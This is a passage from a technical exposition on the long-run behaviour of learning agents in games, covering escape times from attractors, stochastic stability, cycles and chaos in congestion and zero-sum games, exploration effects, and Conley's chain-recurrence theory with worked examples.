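| Step size | V/γ | Mean escape time in updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 20 | about 485 million |
| 0.01 | 10 | about 22,000 |
| 0.02 | 5 | about 148 |

At one update every two hours, 22,000 updates take about five years and 148 take 12 days. An operator who doubles the step size to make a system adapt twice as fast would shorten its stay in the safe basin by a factor of about 150. The length of the stay is also sensitive to errors in V. If the barrier is really 0.08, the 22,000 updates become about 3,000.

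Testing for longer helps little because escapes from a deep basin occur at a nearly constant rate. A system that has stayed for a long time is no less likely to leave in the next hour than it was at the start. If the mean escape time is 22,000 updates, a test of 1,000 updates has about a 4 per cent chance of detecting an escape.

The exponential law also holds for stochastic gradient descent, a standard training method. *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2024) studies a single learner that descends a loss function with many valleys, using noisy gradients and a constant step size γ. In the long run, the time the learner spends near each valley floor is roughly proportional to e^(−E/γ), where the energy E depends on both the loss function and the noise. The learner may therefore spend the most time in a valley that does not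 have the lowest loss. *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2025) gives matching upper and lower bounds on the time to reach the lowest valley. The obstacles that are hardest to cross on the way determine both bounds.

The 2024 work also explains why the usual approximation fails for long-run behaviour. Analysts often replace noisy learning with a stochastic differential equation, which is the mean-field equation plus continuous random noise. This becomes accurate over any fixed length of time as the step size shrinks, but the system takes exponentially long to reach its long-run distribution, and by then the error bound is useless.

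The escape formula assumes that noise persists everywhere, and whether it does depends on the learning rule. A multiplicative-weights agent close to a pure strategy hardly ever tries anything else, and noise barely moves its probabilities. Cauvin and colleagues prove that strict equilibria, where any agent would lose by switching alone, stay stable under their noise, so agents that start close enough to one will probably converge to it. But agents that keep exploring with a constant step can always leave an equilibrium. Without noise, the delivery robots that started at 0.51 stayed in the safe set forever. If they keep exploring, they will eventually switch to the fire exit. Because both meeting places give the same payoff, the robots will spend half their time at each in the long run.

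*Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* (2011) starts learners at an unstable fixed point and finds that the time to leave it grows only with the logarithm of the batch size. For robots that start at exactly 0.5, making batches 100 times larger would delay the departure by about ln 100, or 4.6, time units.

### Which convention lasts longest

A noisy system that moves back and forth between two attractors divides its time between them in proportion to its average stay in each. Suppose the barriers out of them are 0.12 and 0.10. At a step size of 0.01, the average stay in the deeper basin is e², or about 7.4, times as long as in the other, so the system spends 88 per cent of its time there. At a step size of 0.002, the ratio is e¹⁰ and the share is above 99.99 per cent. A state that keeps a positive share of the time as the noise goes to zero is stochastically stable. Foster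 and Young introduced the idea in 1990. Kandori, Mailath and Rob and, separately, Young used it in 1993 to predict which convention a population will follow most of the time.

In their models, the barrier is the number of simultaneous mistakes needed to end a convention. Suppose 30 agents play the job game with each other. Each usually picks the best reply to what the others are doing, but with a small probability ε it picks at random. The joint job is the better choice only if more than two thirds of the agents take it, so about 10 simultaneous mistakes are enough to end a convention of joint work, while ending a convention of solo work takes about 20. If ε is 0.1, the switch from solo to joint work is very roughly 10¹⁰ times rarer than the reverse. The population therefore works solo almost all the time, although joint work would give everyone a higher payoff.

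In two-action games like this one, these models select the risk-dominant equilibrium, in which each agent takes the action that would be better if its partner were equally likely to take either. Here that action is the solo job, which has an expected payoff of 2, compared with 1.5 for the joint job.

Geng and colleagues derive the switching rates for Q-learning in a Stag Hunt. Let R be the payoff when both agents cooperate, S the payoff for cooperating alone, T the payoff for defecting alone and P the payoff when both defect, with R > T > P > S. For learning rate α and batch size B, the rates shrink as

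$$\lambda_{C\to D} \asymp \exp\left[-\frac{B}{\alpha}\,\frac{(R-T)^2}{(T-P)^2}\right], \qquad \lambda_{D\to C} \asymp \exp\left[-\frac{B}{\alpha}\,\frac{(P-S)^2}{(R-S)^2}\right]$$

The ratio B/α takes the place of 1/γ. The formulas hold when exploration is rare but batches are large enough to contain many exploratory actions. In the paper's example, with R = 4, S = 0, T = 2 and P = 1, the barrier is 4 for leaving cooperation and 1/16 for leaving defection. Simulated agents that started by defecting moved to cooperation, and they moved sooner with smaller batches.

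Cooperation is risk-dominant in that example, and Geng and colleagues show that Q-learners always spend more time cooperating when it is. Their formulas also allow Q-learners to spend more time cooperating when it is not. If the solo job paid 2.5 instead of 2 when the other agent turns up for the joint job, solo work would be even more strongly risk-dominant, and the population of 30 would need only about 6 mistakes to abandon joint work. Two Q-learners would still spend most of their time on the joint job, because their barrier to leaving joint work would be 1 and their barrier to leaving solo work only 4/9.

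The predictions differ because the mistakes arise differently. A Q-learner switches when a few unrepresentative samples make the rarely tried action look better than it is. The agents seldom overrate the solo job because its payoff varies little, whereas the joint job's payoff varies between 0 and 3. Predicting which convention will last therefore requires modelling the noise as well as the payoffs.

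There are other ways to make the noise small. *Sample Path Large Deviations for Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2015) establishes how quickly the probability of an unusual path falls as the population grows. *Stochastic Stability Analysis of Perturbed Learning Automata with Constant Step-Size* (2017) applies stochastic stability to reinforcement learners with constant step sizes, where earlier analyses had required shrinking ones. None of these results guarantees a short waiting time. If the barrier is high, a system may be taken out of service long before it reaches the convention that theory predicts.

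### What the equations leave out

A mean-field equation describes an average or an infinite population, but a small group of real agents can behave quite differently. If half of all robot pairs end up in the yard and half at the fire exit, the average robot chooses the yard 50 per cent of the time, although no actual pair behaves that way. Rudd-Jones and colleagues criticise replicator models for this reason. They study individual runs instead, with separate noise terms for exploration, the environment and the gradient updates. This approach also works when the equations are unknown.

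The equations also omit function approximation, treating each probability as a separate entry in a table. In a neural network, every weight affects the agent's behaviour in many states, so a reward in one situation can change what the agent does in others.

Many deep-learning agents also use a replay buffer, a store of past experience that they sample for each update. The learning map then has to include the buffers' contents, which adds an enormous number of dimensions. The same applies to target networks, the older copies of a value network that some agents learn from.

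Most of the worked examples assume that all agents learn in the same way and at the same speed. Barfuss and co-authors tested only identical agents. In the job example, a pair that started at p = 0.4 and q = 0.9 ended in joint work after a temporary dip. If A learns half as fast as B, B gives up before A has learned to turn up, and the same pair ends in solo work. The outcome changes when A's speed falls below about 72 per cent of B's. An inspector would therefore also need to know the agents' relative learning speeds.

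## Cycles, chaos and sudden changes in long-run behaviour

Without noise, the job-choosing agents and the delivery robots nearly always settle into a stable routine. Many other groups of learners never settle, and their strategies may repeat in a cycle or change irregularly for as long as they learn. A small change in learning speed, exploration or the number of agents can switch a system from one kind of long-run behaviour to another.

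### Cycles between opponents

Suppose a guard and a smuggler each choose between a north gate and a south gate every night. If they choose the same gate, the guard gains 1 and the smuggler loses 1. If they choose different gates, the smuggler gains 1 and the guard loses 1. This is Matching Pennies, a zero-sum game, which means that one player's gain is always the other's loss. Let p be the probability that the guard chooses the north gate, and q the probability that the smuggler does. The replicator equation becomes

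$$\dot{p} = p(1-p)(4q-2), \qquad \dot{q} = -q(1-q)(4p-2)$$

In the only equilibrium, the guard and the smuggler both choose each gate half the time. When the smuggler favours the north gate, the guard moves there, so the smuggler switches to the south gate and the guard follows.

Differentiating p(1 − p)q(1 − q) shows that it stays constant along each trajectory. It equals 1/16 at the equilibrium and less everywhere else, so agents that start away from the equilibrium never reach it and instead follow a closed loop. If the guard starts at 0.5 and the smuggler at 0.9, both probabilities swing between 0.1 and 0.9 forever. *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) credits Piliouras and Shamma with the more general result that trajectories in zero-sum games on networks keep returning close to their starting points.

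Multiplicative weights, the step-by-step rule behind the replicator equation, leaves these loops. In log-odds coordinates, ln(p/(1 − p)) and ln(q/(1 − q)), the loops are convex, and each update moves the pair of strategies in a straight line along the tangent to its current loop. A tangent to a convex loop lies outside it, so every update takes the pair to a larger loop.

Near the equilibrium, each update multiplies the distance from it by √(1 + γ²). A pair that starts one percentage point from the equilibrium is ten points away after about 460 updates with a step size of 0.1, or about 46,000 with a step size of 0.01. Smaller steps delay the spiral but do not prevent it. Bailey and Piliouras proved in 2018 that in zero-sum games multiplicative weights moves towards the boundary, where the guard would spend long stretches almost entirely at one gate. Random noise in the payoffs has a similar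 effect, but here the step size alone is enough to cause the spiral.

### No learning rule reaches equilibrium in every game

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) showed that the problem extends beyond the replicator equation to uncoupled learning rules in general, in which an agent may use its own payoffs and the others' behaviour but not the others' payoff functions. *Convergence and Connectivity* (Leonte, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) summarises the theorem as showing that no uncoupled learning dynamic converges to a Nash equilibrium in all games. Most real learners are uncoupled. For example, a company's pricing program does not know its competitors' costs.

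The theorem shows that no deterministic rule is guaranteed to converge in every game, though a rule may still converge in many. A designer who wants to prove convergence therefore has to use some knowledge of the game.

Win or Learn Fast, a method proposed by Bowling and Veloso in 2002, avoids the impossibility theorem by giving agents information that uncoupled learners lack. Agents learn quickly when they are losing and slowly when they are winning. According to *Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues, 2023), this stabilises learning in all games with two agents and two actions. But each agent has to know an equilibrium strategy for itself in advance. In Matching Pennies, the guard's equilibrium strategy is the one that makes the smuggler indifferent between the gates, so calculating it requires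 the smuggler's payoffs.

Milionis and colleagues extended the impossibility to approximate equilibria in 2023, using Conley's theory of dynamical systems, which the next section introduces.

### How common chaos is

In a chaotic system, small differences between starting points grow exponentially until the trajectories are unrelated. The Lyapunov exponent is the average rate of this growth. If it is 0.1 per unit of time, measuring the agents' strategies ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 23 units of time (ln 10 / 0.1).

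Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) found chaos in rock-paper-scissors with two learning agents. A win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, as usual, but a tie gives each agent a small positive or negative payoff. They modelled learning with the replicator equation and identified the chaos by computing Lyapunov exponents. Hussain and colleagues use a version in which a tie gives one agent −0.05 and the other a small positive payoff. The agents' behaviour in this version is chaotic if they do not explore, although the game is almost the same as ordinary rock-paper-scissors.

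Galla and Farmer (2013) asked how typical such behaviour is. They generated two-player games with many actions and random payoffs, and had the players learn by experience-weighted attraction, a model from behavioural economics closely related to Q-learning. Depending on the parameters, learning converged to a unique fixed point, reached one of very many fixed points, or became chaotic. Chotibut and colleagues also cite experiments by Pangallo and co-authors, who found cycles and chaos in two-player games with negatively correlated payoffs, where what is good for one player tends to be bad for the other.

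Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the question to any number of players. They again drew the payoffs at random and held them fixed. They calculated that, in games with very many actions, the range of parameters in which learning converges to a stable fixed point shrinks to zero as the number of players goes to infinity. Leonte and colleagues report that players with low exploration rates failed to converge in groups as small as five.

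These results show what to expect from a game with no particular structure, in which every player's payoff depends on what all the others do. Real systems usually have more structure. For example, a delivery robot deals with a few neighbours, and its payoffs follow from a physical task. A random game is therefore a poor model of any specific system, but the results are still a reason not to assume that a large group of learners will settle down by default.

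### Two roads and too much traffic

Chotibut and colleagues study a simple game in which one can calculate exactly when learning stops settling. A large population of drivers chooses between two roads each day, and each road gets slower in proportion to its traffic. All drivers learn by multiplicative weights. If x is the share of drivers on the first road today, tomorrow's share is

$$x' = \frac{x}{x + (1-x)\,e^{a(x-b)}}$$

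Here b is the share at which both roads are equally slow, and a measures how strongly drivers react. a increases with the learning rate and is proportional to total traffic, because more traffic makes the difference in delay between the roads larger.

At x = b nobody has a reason to switch. Taking log-odds turns the map into

$$\ln\frac{x'}{1-x'} = \ln\frac{x}{1-x} - a(x-b)$$

When x is close to b, a small change in log-odds changes x by b(1 − b) times as much. Each day therefore multiplies a small deviation from b by 1 − ab(1 − b). Deviations shrink if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so b is stable as long as ab(1 − b) is below 2. If the first road carries 70 per cent of the traffic at equilibrium, b is stable as long as a is below 2/0.21, or about 9.5.

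| a, with b = 0.7 | Daily factor | Days for a small deviation to shrink to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.68 | 6 |
| 9 | −0.89 | 20 |
| 9.5 | −0.995 | 460 |
| 10 | −1.1 | never |

The factor is negative because drivers overcorrect. When the first road is too full, so many drivers leave it that the second road is too full the next day. If a is 8 and traffic grows by 20 per cent, a rises to 9.6 and the equilibrium becomes unstable, even though no driver has changed how they learn. Chotibut and colleagues call the critical amount of traffic the system's carrying capacity.

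This is a bifurcation, a change in the number or stability of the convergence sets as a parameter passes a threshold. In the table, recovery becomes very slow just below the threshold, so an inspector might be able to anticipate the change by disturbing the system slightly and measuring how long it takes to recover.

Above the threshold, the behaviour depends on *b*. If *b* is 0.5, the system settles into a two-day cycle, with most drivers on one road one day and on the other the next. Chotibut and colleagues prove that for any other *b*, enough traffic leads to chaos. In their simulations at *b* = 0.7, a two-day cycle gives way to a four-day cycle and then to irregular movement as *a* increases.

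Their proof shows that a cycle of three days exists. By a theorem of Li and Yorke, a continuous map of an interval that has such a cycle also has cycles of every other length. It also has an uncountable set of starting points from which any two trajectories repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate. This property is called Li–Yorke chaos.

With a = 15 and b = 0.7, drivers who start with 20 per cent on the first road produce these shares over the next eleven days:

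99.8, 84, 39, 98, 47, 96, 34, 99, 59, 88 and 33 per cent.

Such a system can still be safe. Chotibut and colleagues show that the share eventually enters an interval and never leaves it. For these values of a and b, the interval's lower end is about 0.30. If safety only requires that at least a quarter of the drivers use the first road, the system stays safe once the share has entered the interval, even though nobody can predict the share on a given day in the distant future.

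### Why games that should converge can fail to

Congestion games are potential games, the best-known class of games in which learning converges. In a potential game, a single function improves whenever any one agent changes its strategy to its own advantage. Many learning rules improve this function continuously until they reach a fixed point. The job game and the robots' meeting game are also potential games.

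The two-road game's potential has a single lowest point, at the equilibrium b. A driver who switches to a faster road lowers the potential slightly, but if too many switch at once, they overshoot the lowest point and the potential ends up higher than before. Convergence therefore depends on the step size as well as on the game. A small enough step restores convergence for a given amount of traffic, but with any fixed step size, convergence fails once there is enough traffic.

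Shrinking the step size over time does not prevent chaos if traffic keeps growing. With steps of 1/√n on day n, the system stays chaotic even if traffic grows only in proportion to √n, doubling each time the number of days quadruples.

Differences between agents do not necessarily prevent instability. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* considers a population in which half the agents learn three times as fast as the other half. The population converges when both learning rates are low, but becomes unstable or chaotic when both rates rise and their ratio stays the same.

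Chotibut and colleagues cite simulations of a more realistic problem by Appavoo and co-authors, in which 20 mobile devices choose among three wireless networks. Multiplicative weights and a variant called EXP3 also failed to reach equilibrium there, and performed worse than simple greedy methods.

### Whether adaptive learning rates help

Agents could try to avoid overcorrecting by adjusting their own learning rates. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues test this in the two-road game. Their drivers compare the average cost of the two roads over all past days, weighting each day by its learning rate. If one road has clearly been better, they take smaller steps to avoid overshooting. If the roads have been about equally good, they take larger steps to explore.

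The system still becomes chaotic in the sense of Li and Yorke if b is not 0.5 and the lowest learning rate the drivers can choose is high enough. This happens because the weighted averages for the two roads become equal whether or not the traffic settles, so drivers who swing between overcrowded roads get the same signal as drivers in a stable equilibrium. Their learning rate converges to the value the rule gives for equally good roads, and from then on they behave almost like drivers with a fixed rate.

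The theorem does not cover rates that can fall below the minimum, so it leaves open whether a more cautious rule could work. A rule based on the size of recent swings rather than on long-run averages would at least use the relevant information.

Li–Yorke chaos also does not guarantee that most trajectories stay irregular. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues point out that the chaotic set need not attract other trajectories. Most may move irregularly for a while and then settle into an ordinary cycle. A test during the irregular period would make the system look permanently chaotic.

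They also find that a chaotic attractor and a periodic one can coexist. With b = 0.4 and a = 26.85, if 20 per cent of drivers start on the first road, the system ends up in the periodic attractor when their rate is fixed, and in the chaotic one when it adapts towards the same value. An adaptive system's long-run behaviour can therefore differ from that of a fixed-rate system even though their rates converge.

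Slow recovery is a less reliable warning sign when a system has more than one attractor. In the same simulations, a separate four-day cycle appears while the original attractor still exists. Agents near the original attractor may recover from small disturbances as quickly as before, but a larger disturbance can now move them permanently to the new cycle.

### Predictions that change what they predict

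The same map also describes performative prediction, in which machine-learning models affect the outcomes they predict. If a traffic app predicts a jam on one road, drivers avoid it and the jam may not occur. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies several models that predict the same outcome and influence it together. One example is a market in which hedge funds forecast prices and then move them by trading on the forecasts.

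In Piliouras and Yu's formal model, each agent fits a linear model and repeatedly adjusts its weights to reduce its squared error. Each agent i has an influence λᵢ on the outcome, comparable to a fund's capital, and these sum to the collective influence L. Piliouras and Yu prove that the agents converge to a point that minimises their total error if the learning rates are small enough. This holds for any number of features and, under mild conditions, from any start where all weights are positive. The agents may also learn at different speeds.

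For a fixed learning rate, a large enough L leads to chaos. Since L is a sum, it can become large enough through one very influential agent or through many small agents joining. The proof covers agents that use two-feature models, start from the same weights and learn at the same rate. Under these conditions, their models stay identical, and the weight on the first feature follows the two-road equation.

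In the simulated example, b is 0.7 and a equals 20η(1 + L), where η is the learning rate, so a = 1 + L when η = 0.05. Suppose each agent has an influence of 1. With eight identical agents, L = 8 and a = 9, which is below the threshold of 9.5, so their predictions settle. Adding a ninth raises a to 10 and makes the equilibrium unstable, even though none of the models has changed and each may have passed its own test.

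At L = 14, the predictions and their errors both move chaotically. They still moved irregularly when Piliouras and Yu gave the agents noisy gradients estimated from only 10 or 100 samples. With the same noise, learning still converged at low learning rates.

The analysis assumes identical agents. Real trading firms use different data and models, which could weaken the synchronised overcorrection. Firms that all build on the same underlying model would be closer to identical.

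### How exploration can restore or destroy stability

With exploration, the guard and smuggler spiral inward instead of looping endlessly. Softmax Q-learning gives rare actions a bonus, which pulls both agents back towards choosing the gates equally often. Hussain and colleagues prove that this kind of learning converges at any positive exploration rate in networks where every pair of neighbours plays a zero-sum game.

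For other network games, they prove convergence to a single equilibrium if every agent's exploration rate τ satisfies

$$\tau > \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta\, d_{\max}$$

Here d_max is the largest number of neighbours any agent has, and δ measures how far the interactions are from zero-sum. In a network of 15 agents, d_max is 2 if they form a ring and 14 if they all interact with each other. For the modified rock-paper-scissors game, with δ = 0.05, the required rates are 0.05 in the ring and 0.35 in the full network. The ring's required rate stays at 0.05 however many agents join, which removes the link between group size and instability that Sanders and colleagues found when all agents interact with each other.

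The bound is sometimes much higher than necessary. In a star network, where one central agent interacts with 100 others, it requires τ above 50δ. Leonte and colleagues replace the number of neighbours with the largest eigenvalue of the network's connection matrix, which is 10 for this star, so their condition requires only τ above 10δ. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (2024) instead gives a separate condition for each agent, so agents with few or weak connections can explore less.

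Leonte and colleagues also apply their condition to random networks in which every connected pair plays the same game. In their experiments, 200 agents with few connections each converged even at low exploration rates. Limiting connections therefore gives designers another way to stabilise a system, since they can often control who interacts with whom, for instance by limiting the communication range of robots in a swarm.

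There are two problems with relying on these conditions. First, they apply to the differential equation, and real agents take finite steps. Suppose the guard and the smuggler use softmax Q-learning with learning rate γ and update from exact expected payoffs. Linearising their updates near the equilibrium shows that it is stable only if

$$\gamma < \frac{2\tau^2}{1+\tau^2}$$

At an exploration rate of 0.1, the agents settle only if their learning rate is below about 0.02. A program that learns faster keeps cycling, even though the theorem about the equation is correct.

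Second, convergence may lead to the wrong place. If the two agents in the job example use softmax Q-learning and have the same probability x of taking the joint job, they follow

$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)\left[(3x-2) - \tau\ln\frac{x}{1-x}\right]$$

The table shows where agents that start close to full joint work end up.

| Exploration rate τ | Final probability of taking the joint job |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.94 |
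| 0.32 | 0.89 |
| 0.33 | 0.002 |

When the exploration rate τ reaches about 0.321, the joint-work attractor merges with the unstable fixed point at the edge of its basin, and both disappear. The agents then shift to solo work. Lowering τ back to 0.30 does not restore joint work, because solo work is still an attractor at that rate and the agents are in its basin. An operator who tries a slightly higher exploration rate for a while can therefore change the system permanently.

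The bound from Hussain and colleagues gives τ above 3.6 for this game. At that rate the agents converge to the same point wherever they start, because they hardly respond to payoffs, but they take the joint job only about 46 per cent of the time.

### Averages and limits at every step

In the two-road game, the average share of drivers on the first road converges to b even when the daily share is chaotic. The log-odds form of the map shows why. Each day lowers the log-odds by a(x − b), so over T days these changes add up to

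$$\ln\frac{x_0}{1-x_0} - \ln\frac{x_T}{1-x_T} = a\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(x_t - b)$$

The left-hand side stays bounded because the share never gets arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, so dividing both sides by aT shows that the average deviation from b shrinks to zero. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues prove that the average also converges to b under their adaptive rates. A similar argument applies to the guard and the smuggler. The log-odds return to their starting values after each full loop, so each gate's average share must be one half.

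Many theorems about learning in games concern such averages, and in some cases they are almost no help in judging safety. Suppose each of the two roads runs through a tunnel that is safe only if it carries at most 80 per cent of the drivers. The roads are identical, so b is 0.5 and the threshold for a is 8. The table shows the long-run behaviour from almost every starting point.

| Traffic | Share on the first road on alternate days | Average share | Average cost relative to the minimum |
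|---|---|---|---|
| At the threshold | 50% every day | 50% | 1.00 |
| 12.5% above | 22% and 78% | 50% | 1.30 |
| 25% above | 14% and 86% | 50% | 1.50 |
| 50% above | 7% and 93% | 50% | 1.74 |
| 150% above | 0.7% and 99.3% | 50% | 1.97 |

From the third row on, one of the tunnels is over its limit every day, although each carries exactly half the drivers on average. Drivers' total delay also approaches twice the minimum, the worst possible value. Delay depends on the square of the share, so a day at 14 per cent does not make up for a day at 86 per cent.

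Averages can also hide chaos. At a = 15 and b = 0.7, once the share has entered its interval, the sum of its deviations from b stays within about 0.4 of zero. The average over any 30 days is therefore within about 1.4 percentage points of 70 per cent, although the share on a single day can be as low as 33 per cent or as high as 99. The system would look almost perfectly stable to an inspector who received only monthly averages.

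Regret, a standard measure of learning performance, is also an average. It is the difference between what an agent earned and what it would have earned by always playing the single best action in hindsight. In the two-road game, average regret is proportional to the variance of the daily share, so an inspector could use it to detect the swings. But this doesn't work in zero-sum games, where, according to Chotibut and colleagues, the average regret of gradient descent with a fixed step size approaches zero even though the strategies diverge.

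A convergent average is enough when the harm adds up over time, as when a road surface wears out in proportion to the number of cars. A daily limit requires a forward-invariant set inside the safe set. In the two-road example, the interval that the traffic never leaves is such a set if all of it lies within the limit.

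## Chain recurrence as a definition of where learning ends up

A limit set describes a trajectory that follows the learning rule exactly. Real learning never follows the rule exactly, because computers round the numbers they store and agents estimate payoffs from samples. These errors often make no difference in the long run, but in some systems even arbitrarily small errors make a trajectory end up far from the exact one.

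This can happen to the job-choosing agents. With softmax Q-learning, joint work stops being an attractor when the exploration rate reaches about 0.3213. At exactly that rate, one fixed point remains near joint work, at which both agents take the joint job with probability 0.878. Agents that start with equal probabilities above 0.878 drift down towards this point and never pass it, so their limit set is the point alone. It meets the 85 per cent standard that B's users depend on. But the drift is also downwards below the point, so if a rounding error takes the agents just below 0.878, they continue to solo work.

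An exploration rate would equal that exact value only by coincidence, but a related problem can arise in zero-sum games without one. Biggar and Shames (2023) explain in *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games* that replicator trajectories that start with every action in use converge to the part of the strategy space that contains the equilibrium. Yet a trajectory that starts very close to this part may first move far away from it. The part can also change abruptly when a payoff changes. In their three-action example, raising one payoff from 3 to 4 means the first player ends up using actions a and c instead of b and c.

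### Pseudo-orbits and chain components

Charles Conley solved this problem in the 1970s by allowing for errors in the definition of what it means to return to a point. Let φ(x, t) be the point that learning reaches from x after time t. An (ε, T)-chain from x to y is a finite sequence of points that starts at x and ends at y, with

$$d\big(\varphi(x_i, t_i),\, x_{i+1}\big) < \varepsilon, \qquad t_i \ge T$$

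Here d is distance. The system learns without error for at least time T, jumps by less than ε, learns for at least T again, and so on. Without the minimum time, the system could reach any state through tiny jumps alone, whatever the learning rule.

Biggar and Shames, in *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph* (2022), say there is a pseudo-orbit from x to y if such a chain exists for every positive ε and T. A point is chain recurrent if it has a pseudo-orbit to itself. Papadimitriou and Piliouras illustrate this with Alice, who follows the system on her computer, and Bob, who controls the rounding errors. A point is chain recurrent if Bob can convince Alice that the point is on a cycle, however precise her computer is.

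Every point of the guard and smuggler's game is chain recurrent. Without errors, the two stay on closed loops around the equilibrium. If they start at the equilibrium and an error raises the smuggler's probability of choosing the north gate from 0.5 to 0.51, they move onto a small loop. After one or more full rounds they return to the same point, and another error can move them to a slightly larger loop. Forty such errors take them to the loop on which both probabilities swing between 0.1 and 0.9. With errors of 0.001, it takes 400. Errors in the opposite direction take them back.

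Two points belong to the same chain component if there are pseudo-orbits between them in both directions. The guard and smuggler's whole strategy space is one component. A chain component is a sink if no pseudo-orbit leaves it. At the critical exploration rate, the point at 0.878 is a chain component but not a sink, because a pseudo-orbit leads from it down to solo work.

Every attractor is a sink chain component. A system can have no sink components, since it can have infinitely many components, each with a pseudo-orbit to a lower one. Biggar and Shames proved that this cannot happen under the replicator dynamic, where a pseudo-orbit leads from every starting point to a sink component.

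### Conley's theorem

When two agents have two actions each, their joint strategy moves in a two-dimensional square. In continuous time, trajectories in a plane can't cross, and by the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem each one approaches a fixed point, a cycle, or a combination of fixed points and the paths between them. With more agents or actions, the theorem no longer applies, and the dynamics can be chaotic.

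Conley's theorem, also called the fundamental theorem of dynamical systems, gives a similar result in any number of dimensions. It divides the space into chain components, where the system can return to its starting point with the help of tiny errors, and the remaining points, to which learning never returns. More precisely, there is a continuous function V, called a Lyapunov function, that stays constant on each chain component and strictly decreases along every trajectory outside them.

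For the job-choosing agents under the replicator equation, one can write such a function down:

$$V(p,q) = p + q - \tfrac{3}{2}pq$$

Differentiating it along a trajectory gives

$$\dot V = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[p(1-p)(3q-2)^2 + q(1-q)(3p-2)^2\right]$$

This is negative everywhere except at the five fixed points, which are therefore the only chain recurrent points.

| Chain component | V | Sink? |
|---|---|---|
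| A always takes the joint job, B never | 1 | no |
| B always takes the joint job, A never | 1 | no |
| Both take it with probability 2/3 | 2/3 | no |
| Both always take it | 1/2 | yes |
| Both never take it | 0 | yes |

Learning moves from higher values of V to lower ones, but a component with a lower V is not always reachable from one with a higher V. Solo work has a lower V than joint work, yet no pseudo-orbit leads from joint work to solo work, because V would first have to rise. V is also unrelated to how good an outcome is. In this example, the sink with the higher payoff has the higher V.

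### Where noisy learning with shrinking steps ends up

Learning from samples produces exactly the kind of errors that pseudo-orbits allow for, provided the steps shrink. Benaim (1996), in *A Dynamical System Approach to Stochastic Approximations*, considered learning of the form

$$x(t+1) = x(t) + \gamma_t\left[F(x(t)) + U(t) + b(t)\right]$$

where U is random noise and b is a systematic error. The theorem has these conditions:

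- F is continuous, and the mean-field equation has exactly one trajectory through each point.
- The steps γₜ shrink to zero but add up to infinity.
- x stays in a bounded region, as probabilities always do.
- The systematic error b shrinks to zero.
- The noise, multiplied by the step sizes, adds up to less and less over any fixed stretch of the equation's time.

Under these conditions, the limit set of noisy learning is connected and internally chain transitive, meaning that pseudo-orbits within the set link any two of its points in both directions. If the noise is random, this holds with probability one.

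The last condition is weaker than the usual requirement that the squared steps have a finite sum. For independent noise with a bounded fourth moment, it is enough that the cubed steps have a finite sum, which allows steps of 1/√t. After 10,000 updates, an agent with these steps needs only about 100 more to cover one unit of the equation's time, far fewer than with steps of 1/t. *Stochastic approximation in non-markovian environments revisited* (2026) states a version of the theorem for noise that depends on a changing state. An agent has such noise if its rewards depend on the state its last actions left the environment in.

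Benaim's simplest example is a point that moves in one direction around a circle and stops at either of two rest points. Exact trajectories always end at a rest point, but noisy ones may go around forever, because ever smaller errors can push the point past each rest point in turn. The theorem therefore allows three limit sets: the two rest points and the whole circle. It rules out a half circle between the rest points, since the only way back to its start is through the other half.

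The theorem cannot be strengthened without further assumptions about the noise. Benaim showed that any connected, internally chain recurrent set is the limit set for some sequence of errors that meets the conditions, so even an unstable fixed point is a possible limit. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* illustrates this with a different flow on a circle, where ruling out one of the two rest points requires further assumptions about the noise.

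If a system has a Lyapunov function that decreases everywhere except at isolated fixed points, Benaim's theorem implies convergence to one of them. Noisy job-choosing agents with shrinking steps therefore end at one of the five points in the table. Without such a function, learning may not converge even if every exact trajectory does, because the trajectories may connect the fixed points in a loop. On the edge of the guard and smuggler's square, for example, each trajectory runs from one corner to the next, and small errors at the corners are enough to keep learning going around all four.

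Agents that keep adapting do not meet Benaim's conditions because their steps never shrink to zero. These agents can eventually escape a sink component.

### A game that no learning rule can settle

Game theorists have traditionally expected learning to end at a Nash equilibrium. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) proved that the following game, which Kohlberg and Mertens published in 1986, has no learning rule whose chain recurrent points are exactly its Nash equilibria.

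| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Middle** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Its equilibria form a closed loop. The loop runs from top left to top right, middle right, the central cell, bottom centre, bottom left and back to top left. Along each segment, one player switches between two actions with equal payoffs, and every mixture of the two is also an equilibrium. The loop lies in a four-dimensional strategy space, because each player's mixed strategy has two free probabilities.

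No continuous learning rule can have this loop as its entire chain recurrent set. If one did, every trajectory would approach the loop. Imagine a soap film stretched across the loop. Learning moves each point of the film, and after enough time the whole film would lie inside a thin tube around the loop, with its edge still running once around the tube. A film with that edge must either leave the tube or tear, and a continuous learning rule cannot tear it. Some points must therefore never approach the loop.

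Milionis and colleagues make this rigorous with the Conley index, which in this case records the holes in a set. An attracting set that draws in the whole strategy space must have the same holes as that space. The strategy space has no holes and the loop has one, so the loop cannot be such a set.

The proof covers any deterministic, continuous rule that depends only on the current strategies, in continuous or discrete time. It allows agents to know each other's payoffs, which Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem does not. It does not cover rules that use randomness or memory, and Milionis and colleagues note that some random rules converge to approximate equilibria.

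The game is degenerate, meaning that it depends on exact ties between payoffs. Almost all games are nondegenerate, and each nondegenerate game has a suitable rule. Under this rule, play moves straight towards one chosen equilibrium, at a speed proportional to the total amount the players could gain by switching strategies. The speed is zero at every equilibrium, so any other equilibria are also fixed points.

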